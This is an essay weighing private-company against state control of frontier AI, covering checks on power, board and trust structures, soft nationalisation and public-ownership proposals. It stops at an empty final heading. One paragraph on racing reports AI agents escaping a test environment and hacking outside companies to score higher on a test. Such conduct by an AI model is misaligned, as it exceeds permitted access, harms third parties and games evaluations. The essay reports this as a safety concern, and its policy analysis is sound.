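# Company control or state control of advanced AI: which leaves more checks on power

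## What concentrated power over AI means and what limits it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and a frontier developer is any organisation, private or public, that trains them. Nearly all of today's frontier developers are private companies. Governments buy from them, regulate them and want more say in what they build. Some people fear companies that voters can't dismiss, while others fear that AI could make governments strong enough to ignore courts, elections and public resistance. Both groups worry about concentration of power, in which the ability to decide for others shifts to fewer people.

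In December 2026 the strongest publicly available systems come from three American developers: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek are some months behind, but China produces the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A 2025 estimate cited in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) put the three American companies' share of business use through programming interfaces at 88%. The hardware market is at least as concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia had 83% of AI chip sales by value in early 2026 and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. The United States and China host the leading developers, Taiwan has the chip factories, and the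 European Union influences AI mostly by regulating other countries' products.

### Four sources of power

"Power over AI" can mean the power to sell it, to arm soldiers with it, to regulate it or to shape what it tells people. Mann's (1986) sociological history, *The Sources of Social Power*, helps to separate these meanings by distinguishing four sources of power, each with its own kind of organisation. Ideological power comes from organisations that supply meaning, norms and ritual, such as churches. Economic power comes from control over how people produce, distribute and consume goods. Military power is "the social organization of concentrated lethal violence", a definition Mann settled on in a 2012 preface. His earlier definition referred to coercion, which would also have covered a boss who threatens to sack someone. Political power is the central regulation of life within a territory,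 and according to Mann, only states have it.

An AI company starts with economic power and a little ideological power, since its training choices affect what millions of people read when they ask a question. A state starts with political and usually military power. But each kind of power can turn into another. Domhoff's *The Four Networks Theory of Power* compares power to energy in physics, which changes form and has no basic form. It gives the example of medieval merchants who wanted protection from bandits and access to new markets, so they lent kings the money for larger armies. Those armies took territory where the merchants could then trade. Something similar could happen with AI. A developer might sell a model to the tax office, the police and the army, and at first earn only revenue. Once officials cannot do their jobs without the model, the seller's terms of use start to work like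 policy. A government can do the reverse, using a licence or a large contract to steer what a company makes.

Mann's critics, including Perry Anderson and Gianfranco Poggi, objected to his split between military and political power, arguing that a state's rule rests on force anyway. Mann replied that armies stage coups, and that many armed forces, from feudal levies to modern guerrillas, have stood largely outside any state. With AI the split matters even inside a state, because the minister who legally commands an automated weapon may not be the person whose instructions its software follows. Mann also accepts that sources of power sometimes fuse, as economic and political power did in the Soviet state. People who oppose public ownership of AI fear this kind of fusion.

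### When concentration becomes extreme

Monopolies and dictatorships already concentrate power, and people have often undone them. Stead and Hobbs therefore call a concentration of power "extreme" only if it meets three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire the power, which may be economic, political, military or ideological. The holders must use it to severely disempower most people. And the concentration must become entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

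The third condition matters most. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, so anyone who predicts it has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. They might fail because AI could weaken the usual limits on a regime, which are that rulers die, supporters change their minds, and foreign rivals catch up. A regime today cannot be sure that its followers will stay loyal, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, whereas AI systems might hold the same values indefinitely.

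In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describes three routes to such an outcome. First, a small group could use AI to seize control of a government or another powerful institution. The second route is economic. AI companies could come to provide most of a government's revenue, removing its self-interested reason to keep citizens healthy, educated and content, or a single company or country could grow richer than everyone else combined. Third, secrecy, the speed of events, biased AI advisers or deliberate manipulation could leave people unable to tell what is happening or organise against it.

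Experts whom Hadshar consulted disagree about which route matters most, and she expects the routes to reinforce one another. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she described how power could become concentrated without a coup. In that scenario, elections continue, voters grow richer and choose whoever offers them the most, and a handful of people settle foreign policy and investment out of public view. These are scenarios, and Hadshar calls the economic ones quite speculative and the third route the least studied.

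### Five checks on power

A check on power is anything that lets someone else refuse, expose, match, overrule or remove the person who holds it. All five kinds of check apply to both companies and governments, but in different forms.

| Check | Everyday example | Against a company | Against a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A driver will not take out a bus with faulty brakes | Engineers decline to build a feature | Soldiers decline to fire on a crowd |
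| Exposure | A local newspaper prints a councillor's expenses | An employee reveals a buried safety test | An auditor reveals a secret surveillance programme |
| Rivalry | A customer leaves one phone company for another | Business users move to a competing developer | Another state, or a well-funded opposition, matches its means |
| Legal overruling | A tribunal reverses an unfair dismissal | A regulator blocks a merger | A court strikes down a decree |
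| Removal | A club's members vote out the treasurer | The board dismisses the chief executive | Voters turn out the ruling party |

The checks depend on one another, so the failure of one can lead to the failure of others. Exposure achieves little unless someone can then overrule or remove the offender, and a court's judgment needs officials who will carry it out. Citizens hold a government to their own goals by voting, but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* notes that people in office can resist by restricting speech, and AI gives them more means to do so. States have historically used pandemics, security threats and economic shocks to take measures that bypass the normal checks, which is why *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes expiry dates for emergency AI systems and independent boards that can revoke the systems' authorisation.

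### Why AI weakens refusal

Refusal has needed the least design of the five. It exists because large undertakings take many people, and whoever runs one has to persuade them that the work is at least acceptable. By Hadshar's figures, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Heads of state have also depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn on them, and company heads on boards and executives. Stead and Hobbs call this group the ruling coalition. Everyone else has had some leverage through their labour, spending, military service and cooperation with officials.

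AI can remove people's power to refuse orders without anyone intending it. An organisation may replace a person with a system that does the job as well, faster and for less money. Nobody in that post can then refuse an order, so fewer people are able to stop it before it is carried out. Military competition adds to the pressure, because commanders may feel that it would be irresponsible to keep people in jobs that machines do faster and more cheaply. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares this with the history of nuclear weapons, in which human control was necessary to avoid a world war, and asks whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons could allow for the same kind of disobedience. It also suggests that each country should insist that its *adversaries* keep humans in command.

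Civilians lose leverage in a similar way. A strike has no force if the employer can replace the strikers with AI. A state that taxes AI capital instead of wages has less reason to respond to wage earners. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this problem to the one in oil-rich states.

How far this goes depends on how much human work AI replaces. Hadshar cites a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task by 2047, but put full automation of every occupation at 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, yet the answers are almost seventy years apart, so the survey is weak evidence, and AI has advanced a good deal since. She also gives reasons why AI might not concentrate power. Tasks that only people can do might become scarce and valuable. Competition might leave many groups with equally strong AI. A would-be autocrat may hesitate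 to depend on an AI that seems unreliable, since it might turn on its user.

Developers can also restore some of the check that human refusal provides by training AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with a seizure of power. This is promising, but whoever trains a model controls its refusals and can change them in every copy at once. An army's supplier has no such control over soldiers' consciences. A few executives hold this ability under company control, and a few officials hold it under state control. Stead and Hobbs see the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War as a warning of conflicts to come.

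### From reporting to ownership

Between a wholly private developer and a state-owned one lie several steps, here in rough order of how much they demand of the company:

1. Reporting: the developer tells the government what it is training and what the system can do.
2. Testing before release: government or outside evaluators examine the system before customers get it.
3. Licensing: the developer needs permission to train or release a system, and the government may say no.
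4. Directed use: the government tells the developer whom to serve, whom to turn away or what to build.
5. Shareholding: the state buys part of the company, perhaps with seats on the board.
6. Ownership: the state takes over the whole company, which is nationalisation in the strict sense.

More extensive measures face higher legal hurdles. A US president can take some of them under existing law, but *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a paper from the legal research institute LawAI, says that a comprehensive licensing programme should not, in the vast majority of cases, be created without Congress.

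In 2024 governance researchers used the term "soft nationalisation" for a gradual climb up these steps, in which state control grows while the company stays in private hands. They rejected the popular picture of a new Manhattan Project. They thought full nationalisation of the American developers was unlikely because the parent companies were each worth more than a trillion dollars, had integrated AI research into the rest of their business and would fight in court, and because American policy favoured private competition. They expected the US government to choose from about thirteen groups of measures as its security worries grew, and to take ownership only as a last resort. Readers objected at the time that a government that truly feared superintelligence would find a way around the legal and financial obstacles. State control can also shrink, as it did in January 2025 when President Trump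 repealed his predecessor's order on safe AI, which included reporting duties.

Ownership is a poor guide to who controls AI. The Chinese government exerts control over DeepSeek, a private start-up, without owning it. Chinese rules require the answers of DeepSeek's models to align with "core socialist values", and the company censors the topics that the government wants censored. Hadshar describes the reverse case in a fictional scenario, where the US government puts all AI development under a council on which the leading company, Apex, holds only three of nine seats. But Apex also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers, and within a few years its executives shape every major decision, although the council keeps formal authority. Owners can also lose power while keeping their property. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) gives the example of England's landed aristocracy,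 which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost ground to entrepreneurs.

### When companies and states strengthen each other

In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) reject the view that a limit on the power of companies is always a gain for governments, and vice versa. If that view were right, the choice between company and state control would come down to whom one trusts more. Singh and Reuel sort the dealings between states and AI companies into four types, based on which side acts and whether the other ends up stronger or weaker, and give a case of each.

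Two of the cases fit a contest between companies and states. Russian operators used Meta's platforms to interfere in the 2016 US election, which weakened a state's control over its own vote. The European Union's digital laws weaken companies through audits, transparency duties and fines of up to 6% of annual turnover. In the other two cases, one side strengthens the other. DeepSeek strengthens the Chinese state, whose agencies have built the company's models into government services and surveillance. The second Trump administration strengthened American developers when it removed rules and backed Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX to invest up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure.

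The Meta case also shows that the public can become freer when the state loses power. The same platforms carried dissent and independent news to Russians until Moscow banned Facebook and Instagram in 2022. Singh and Reuel record this effect, but their framework doesn't account for it because it measures power only between companies and states and leaves out citizens. In an example from an anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgements of 272 specialists, the three largest AI companies amass data about the public and sell it to the government, which uses it for surveillance. The companies and the government both gain at the expense of the people under surveillance, a loss that a framework without citizens can miss.

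Singh and Reuel concede that they have no numerical measure of power and follow only the first effect of each move. Later effects may shift power the other way. For example, a government that relies on a company's surveillance tools grows stronger at first, but may later be unable to govern without the company.

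## The case for several private companies

Rivalry, one of the five checks, arises almost by default when several private companies develop AI. Customers can switch developers without waiting for a court or an election, and competitors have the expertise and motive to reveal what a developer wants to hide. The main argument for keeping frontier AI in several private companies is that a country would lose this check by merging them.

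Hadshar and Tom Davidson set out that argument in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They asked whether the United States and its allies should move to a single project, in which only one organisation may train frontier AI. A country that requires companies to get permission to train does not have a single project if more than one company can get that permission.

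### What a merger would remove

Hadshar and Davidson first argue that rival companies can check one another. A merged project would hold the computing power, staff and money now spread across several companies, so it would be stronger than any of them. Few people outside it would know enough to catch it misbehaving, or gain anything by doing so. If a developer today trained its models to favour its own interests when advising customers, a competitor could test those models, publish the results and win the customers over. With no competitors, the public would have to rely on auditors, and the project might refuse to let them in.

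Second, companies that compete for customers have to sell good systems soon, widely and cheaply. A single project could keep its best systems to itself without losing anything. Forethought treats such withholding as a loss of power for everyone else, because it expects future systems to let people do far more than today's chatbots do.

Third, the project and the government would grow closer. Any government will want to work with frontier developers, but a president has limited attention to divide among them. A single project would get all of that attention, along with state resources other than AI. Each side would then find it harder to refuse the other.

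All three changes make a coup easier. A small group could keep the strongest systems for itself. It could also more easily give them a secret loyalty (a hidden disposition to serve one person or group), because fewer outsiders would be able to find it. Hadshar and Davidson also worry that if fewer people have real influence, humanity will probably explore fewer kinds of future.

A government could try to avoid these dangers by setting limits on a single project. The project might do only the basic training and safety testing, and let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. The law could require it to publish its risk analyses and bar it from lobbying or buying media companies. Forethought doubts that such limits would last, because they would depend on government policy. A company that stops selling good products loses money whatever the government thinks, but a project that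 has become too powerful for its overseers to control can ignore them. This is a strong point, although competition also depends partly on policy, since a government that wants fewer developers can let them merge.

Hadshar and Davidson published their argument as a rough research note, and they call it very unclear whether a single project would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, below 10%, and accept that a higher figure could change their conclusion. They also think the number of projects matters less than how well they are run.

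### Favouritism and protected monopoly

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in 2026 against government stakes in AI companies, a much milder measure than a single project. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government own half of each large AI company, and Trump administration officials had reportedly discussed taking shares. Thierer expects any such stake to lead to favouritism, with companies putting their effort into pleasing officials once officials decide which companies deserve support.

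He expects protected monopoly to follow, drawing on the work of the economist Alfred Kahn. In 1971, Kahn described how a regulator that must answer for an industry's performance comes to depend on the companies already in it, so it shields them from newcomers. This is one form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator consistently serves the industry it regulates at the public's expense. President Carter later recruited Kahn to reform the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and fares, and Kahn concluded that the only remedy was to abolish it.

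Thierer's best recent example is US Steel, where the Trump administration used a special stake to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government with the same hold over an AI developer could pressure it over what its models tell people. Thierer points out that the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission has already threatened American broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war.

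The steel case supports his claim well, since a limited stake was enough to overrule a business decision. His older examples mostly concern regulated private companies, so they are evidence against certain kinds of regulation more than against public ownership. He also calls AI one of the most competitive technology sectors in history, which is hard to reconcile with three companies holding 88% of business use.

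Thierer and Forethought would also disagree about what to do next. Forethought is open to a central body that approves each large step up in training while several companies keep competing, but Thierer thinks that licensing itself leads to regulated monopoly. Someone can therefore accept the case for several companies and still want the government to regulate them closely.

### Whether competition would last

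The several AI companies competing today may eventually be reduced to one. Gautam Mukunda, who writes about management for Bloomberg, argues in The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* that investors' valuations of these companies make sense only if one company ends up with a monopoly. He gives no calculation, but if he is right, investors expect the competition to end.

Forethought replies that rising costs lead to fewer companies but not necessarily to one. If AI brings in more than twice what it costs to train a frontier system, two companies can split the market and both cover their costs. For example, if revenue is $300 billion and training a system costs $100 billion, two developers would each take in $150 billion and have $50 billion left after training, while three would break even. This calculation assumes that customers divide evenly, which they may not do if one system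 is clearly the best. American antitrust law also discourages monopoly.

AI that does AI research could produce a single winner much faster. If a developer's systems keep improving their successors, its lead might grow until nobody could catch up or resist it, a position called a decisive strategic advantage. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing for its stock-market listing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that automating AI research is Anthropic's core business plan. Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

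Hadshar and Davidson suggest having outsiders oversee how the leading company trains and uses its systems. They also suggest requiring the company to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell rival developers the weights, or trained parameters, of models made with a tenth of the effective computing power. They think these measures, done well, could make a decisive advantage very unlikely. But only a government could impose them, so private competition needs the protection of a state capable of regulating what might be the most powerful company in the country.

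Rivalry can also weaken while the number of companies stays the same. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors, owned 13.4% of the company after its November 2026 listing, and Amazon owned 14.6%. These shares carry no vote on general matters. But Google also supplies Anthropic with computing capacity and has agreed to provide up to $10 billion more in financing, subject to conditions. Suppliers' contracts determine when Anthropic can draw such money and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner notes that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Still, a competitor that owns part of the company has less to gain from exposing its faults than one that doesn't.

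### Racing and security

Competition also gives every developer a reason to hurry. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two outside companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause training, and later said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the difficulty of slowing down as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each does worse by cooperating alone. A developer that slows down alone loses customers to the others. By Mowshowitz's reading of its listing documents, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its premises but will slow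 down only if the whole industry does.

The escape does not prove that rivalry made OpenAI careless, since a single project rushing to beat China could make the same mistake. Forethought accepts that merging the Western companies would reduce racing between them, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can also race, and regulation can slow several companies at once. Competition also sometimes rewards safety. Companies examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and sell safer products if customers can tell the difference. That last condition is hard to meet, since OpenAI's customers had no way to judge its test environment before the escape.

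Merging the companies could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling their computing power might lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time to slow down when AI becomes dangerous. But China might pool its own resources in response, or blockade Taiwan to slow the Americans down. A large project might also be bureaucratic and less inventive. And politicians who had merged the companies to beat China would find it hard to explain a pause.

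Security is just as uncertain. A single project has fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. It is also a more valuable target, so foreign spies might attack it earlier and with more resources. If it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than several companies combined. Hadshar and Davidson think a single project would do more to protect model weights from minor thieves than from China, which has the means to steal them and would have an even stronger motive. They expect the US government to be able to protect several companies, but they say they are not experts on this and could be wrong about the whole question if it can't.

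### Boards and trusts

Even when competition disciplines a company, its chief executive may face few checks from inside it. In 2023 OpenAI seemed to have an unusually strong internal check, because the directors of the nonprofit that controlled the business could dismiss its chief executive whatever investors wanted. That November they fired Altman, reportedly in part over safety. After nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the board reinstated him, and the directors who had worried most about safety lost their seats. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, adds that prominent safety researchers later left to start competing companies.

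More about the dispute came out in May 2026, during Elon Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit against OpenAI. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) reports that two of the former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified about the decision. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that Altman told the court there had been misunderstandings and he had not tried to deceive the board.

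Whoever was right, the directors had the legal power to remove Altman but could not keep him out, because employees refused to work for the company without him. Their threat to leave was credible because competition gave them other places to work. In this case, competition strengthened the staff, who used their power to protect the chief executive.

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School see a wider danger in such boards. Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, is the only business they know of besides OpenAI and Anthropic that has given guardians of its mission the power to override investors. Its independent directors announced in 2021 that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Unilever, the parent company, overruled them and gave the licensee permanent rights. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI's directors had also achieved the opposite of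 what they wanted. Two failures in three cases are not enough to settle the matter, but in both the guardians had formal authority and too little support from the people they needed.

OpenAI tried to end the nonprofit's control in December 2024. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, objected, and in October 2025 they accepted a compromise. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the terms. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the directors of the new for-profit company and can remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and its chair may not sit on the company's board.

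Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the revised plan much better than the first one but weaker than the previous arrangement, under which the nonprofit controlled the management of the business. When the deal closed, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so most of them would be supervising themselves. Two-thirds of the shareholders can also dismiss directors, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the critic Weissman called the nonprofit's control illusory because it had never imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit did try once, in 2023, and its failure is stronger evidence for his view. State officials, however, did change OpenAI's plan from outside the company.

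Anthropic has a different structure. It is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh the public interest against profit but does not make them answer to the public. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company created a separate body of five trustees because of this gap. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect four of its seven directors, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Zinner explain. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, so they can outvote ordinary shareholders and choose the other three directors. That share lapses once the company that holds it has included fewer than three of the co-founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

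Directors ordinarily hire and fire the chief executive, so the trust could in principle have Dario Amodei removed from that post. As *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out, the trust has no direct say in daily management or strategy, so it has to act through the directors it picks. The trustees also choose their own successors. It is less clear who can overrule them, because the trust agreement is not public, as *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes. In June 2026 Fried praised the arrangement because a large majority of investors could abolish the trust, which would keep the trustees from going too far. People who want the trustees to stand up to investors will see the same power as a flaw. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees, who have their own class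 of voting shares, side with them. The staff could therefore decide a dispute between the trust and Anthropic's founders, as OpenAI's staff did in that company's dispute.

### Staff as a check

Employees of AI companies have also tried to influence policy. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that earlier in 2026 nearly a thousand people at the two companies urged their employers to resist pressure from the US military, a powerful customer, to loosen limits on the use of AI.

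"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026, was a larger but weaker example of staff restraining their employers. It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, all from companies building frontier AI (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and more than 1,200 by the next (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary. Amodei signed, and OpenAI endorsed the effort in a statement (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*), so the employees were hardly defying their employers. They and their managers were asking the government to help them out of the prisoner's dilemma, which suggests that many people inside these companies do not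 expect competition alone to keep AI safe.

Employees can put pressure on an AI developer only while it needs them, and Anthropic's plan to automate AI research would reduce its need for staff. The company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't automate, so competition gives it a reason to weaken this check on its power.

OpenAI's staff defeated its board in 2023 by threatening to quit, which worked because the company would have been almost worthless without them. A developer whose models can do most of the work could survive a walkout for longer, whether the staff were defending a chief executive or trying to stop one. Engineers who supervise AI-written code instead of writing their own may also read less code closely, which would make them less likely to notice something the public ought to know. A few researchers whom the company can't replace may still gain influence from automation.

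## The case for government control or public ownership

People who want governments to control AI doubt that competitors, boards and employees can restrain the companies that build it. They make three main arguments, which often get mixed together. The security argument is that only a state can protect and direct a technology this dangerous. The public ownership argument is that whoever runs a technology that affects everyone should answer to voters and pay them. The legitimacy argument is that an elected government has a better claim than a chief executive to decide how to use such power.

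A person can accept one of these without accepting the others. For example, a government can guard a company's computers without owning its shares, or collect dividends from a company that handles its own security.

### The security argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the security argument in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay from June 2024. He thought no start-up could handle superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He believed a start-up could not keep its model weights from Chinese spies, and he did not want its chief executive to command what might be a decisive weapon. He predicted that by 2026 or 2027 people in the Pentagon and Congress would be asking whether the United States needed its own Manhattan Project to build AGI, and that some form of government project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He expected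 the companies to join more or less voluntarily, on terms like a defence contractor's.

The first part of this has held up fairly well. In early 2026, during a contract dispute with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. But as of December 2026, there is no government project. In March, Altman said that it might be better if the government built AGI, but that this did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory", Futurism reported. Aschenbrenner also expected the government to bring the developers together. Instead, the Department of War signed an agreement with OpenAI and labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain.

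Tech Policy Press uses a looser definition of nationalisation, which includes shareholdings, subsidies, export controls and security vetoes. By that definition, the nationalisation of AI has already begun. Researchers forecast this soft nationalisation in 2024, and so far their forecast has been more accurate than Aschenbrenner's. *What AI nationalization could really look like* points out that steering a company is easier and cheaper than taking it over.

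That article also describes a more modest security argument. In 2023 the AI strategist Charles Jennings proposed "to nationalize key parts of AI" under a new public commission. Such proposals raise the question of who decides when a system is powerful enough to need public oversight. In 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Someone who agrees with that decision may still not want a private company to make it.

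Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and the economist Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, made a broader case in May 2026. They worry that rogue actors could use AI to disrupt banks and power grids or to design a lethal pathogen. They compare AI to nuclear technology, which states control under international treaties because it can destroy cities as well as generate electricity.

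Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, replies that inspectors can fence off a reactor and count its uranium, but AI consists of code and know-how that have already spread around the world. Anyone can download a capable Chinese model. He also expects a state-run developer to be slower and less inventive. His point about spread is convincing for today's models. The next generation is easier to guard, because training it takes huge data centres that only a few companies can afford, and Khanna accepts that the nuclear comparison works best for the most capable models. But the best downloadable models are only months behind those, so a government that restricted access to its own country's frontier AI would have exclusive control for only months, unless other countries did the same.

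The nuclear comparison also supports public ownership less than it seems to, because private companies own most American nuclear power plants and run them under federal licences. If AI followed that model, the security argument would justify strict licensing and government guards, but it would not settle whether the state should own AI companies.

### Who would own what

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Bernie Sanders argues for public ownership because developers trained their models on books, songs, code and conversations that millions of people produced, mostly without asking or paying them. He concludes that the public should share the wealth and have a direct say in what the companies do.

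The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would make AI companies pay a tax in shares. A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones and give them to the Treasury, which would then own half the company. If the company later issued more shares, for example to pay its staff, it would owe the Treasury an equal number. The government would pay nothing, and the company would keep its cash, computers and employees. The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue, including chipmakers, data-centre owners and robotics companies. Companies with other large businesses, such as Google, would first have to split off their AI operations.

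Sanders's Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give everyone in the country more than $1,000. That payout would be $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each of about 340 million people. But the People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank that supports the plan, values the shares from Anthropic, OpenAI and a separated Google AI business at just over $1 trillion. Most of the $7 trillion would presumably come from companies that sell chips and computing power. The dividend would therefore depend mainly on shares in these suppliers, but the public would need to own the developers to control frontier AI.

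A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from lists drawn up by Senate and House leaders, and no more than four could belong to one party. They would serve five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Sanders promised in his essay that the government would have equal representation on each company's board, but the bill requires the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow. That might be more than half the board, because many small shareholders never vote. These directors could put workers' welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

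Roll Call (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. Investors on a panel described by the Daily Maverick (2026) ruled out a 50% stake, but accepted the principle and suggested 5 to 10% in exchange for doing business in the United States.

In DBS's *AI and National Interest with Dr. Anthony Annett*, Baig and Annett leave open whether the public sector should nationalise AI or hold a substantial part of its equity. They argue that the public deserves a dividend because publicly funded research made today's AI possible. They also think public ownership would make it harder for a few rich companies to turn their wealth into political power.

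The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan E. Sanders share these worries but expect a large public stake to make the problems worse. In Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, they argue that a government that profits from AI companies will want their share prices to rise, so it will relax rules, discourage competitors and push people to use AI whether or not it suits the task. They would rather tax the companies and fund a public alternative, such as Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions built on public supercomputers. Apertus doesn't match the best private models, but far more information about how it works is public.

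The People's Policy Project answers that critics of state ownership contradict one another. Some say the state will chase profit and neglect regulation, while others say it will overregulate companies because officials don't care about profit. It argues that the result depends on what officials want, citing Norway's state energy company, which makes money, and the US Postal Service, which often doesn't. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks state ownership always goes wrong in the same way. It works less well for this bill, which ties the annual payout to the fund's market value. A safety rule that halved the companies' share prices would eventually halve everyone's payout, and voters would complain to politicians.

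The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, worries that the bill could weaken competition between AI companies. American law bars the same person from serving as a director of two competing companies, because the companies might then coordinate. Under the bill, directors with the same official goals would sit on the board of every large AI company. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors and requires it to publish its votes every quarter, but it is unclear how anyone would enforce the ban on coordination. Even without secret deals, having the same half-owner could make developers compete less, as Google's stake in Anthropic might.

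Schneier and Nathan Sanders went further two months later in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They argue that the two companies may never make a lasting profit, because models cost a great deal to train, lose their value within months and compete with free ones. If investors give up on the companies, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take over both entirely and separate their research from their computing. The research side would become something like the national laboratories, supervised by Congress. The computing side would work like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and strict rules on prices. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and researchers would earn civil-service pay.

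This proposal avoids the objection that Schneier and Nathan Sanders raise to the Sanders bill, since a public agency has no share price to protect. But it depends on the companies failing, and Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Civil-service pay could also drive away the researchers who make the companies worth taking over. Schneier and Nathan Sanders accept that some researchers will leave if private developers still pay more.

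In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues for nationalization without waiting for a market crash. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. He points to a draft bill from Anthropic that, by his account, would have regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. He also notes that a senior researcher there sees a greater than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, yet keeps building it. Outsiders can't tell whether such people are making something that could end humanity or inflating a financial bubble.

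Many readers took Ackerman to be proposing a bailout, partly because France had paid heavily for the industries it nationalised in the 1980s. Three days later he published a clarification, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). He wrote that the state should take whole companies and pay their owners nothing, because this "is a sovereignty question", and suggested using the Defense Production Act.

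The Fifth Amendment is an obstacle because it requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Somin (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, argues that even the Sanders bill would break this rule. Sanders can at least reply that his bill is a tax. Ackerman can't say the same of his plan, which relies on a law for directing production, a doubtful basis for taking ownership of a company.

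### The legitimacy argument

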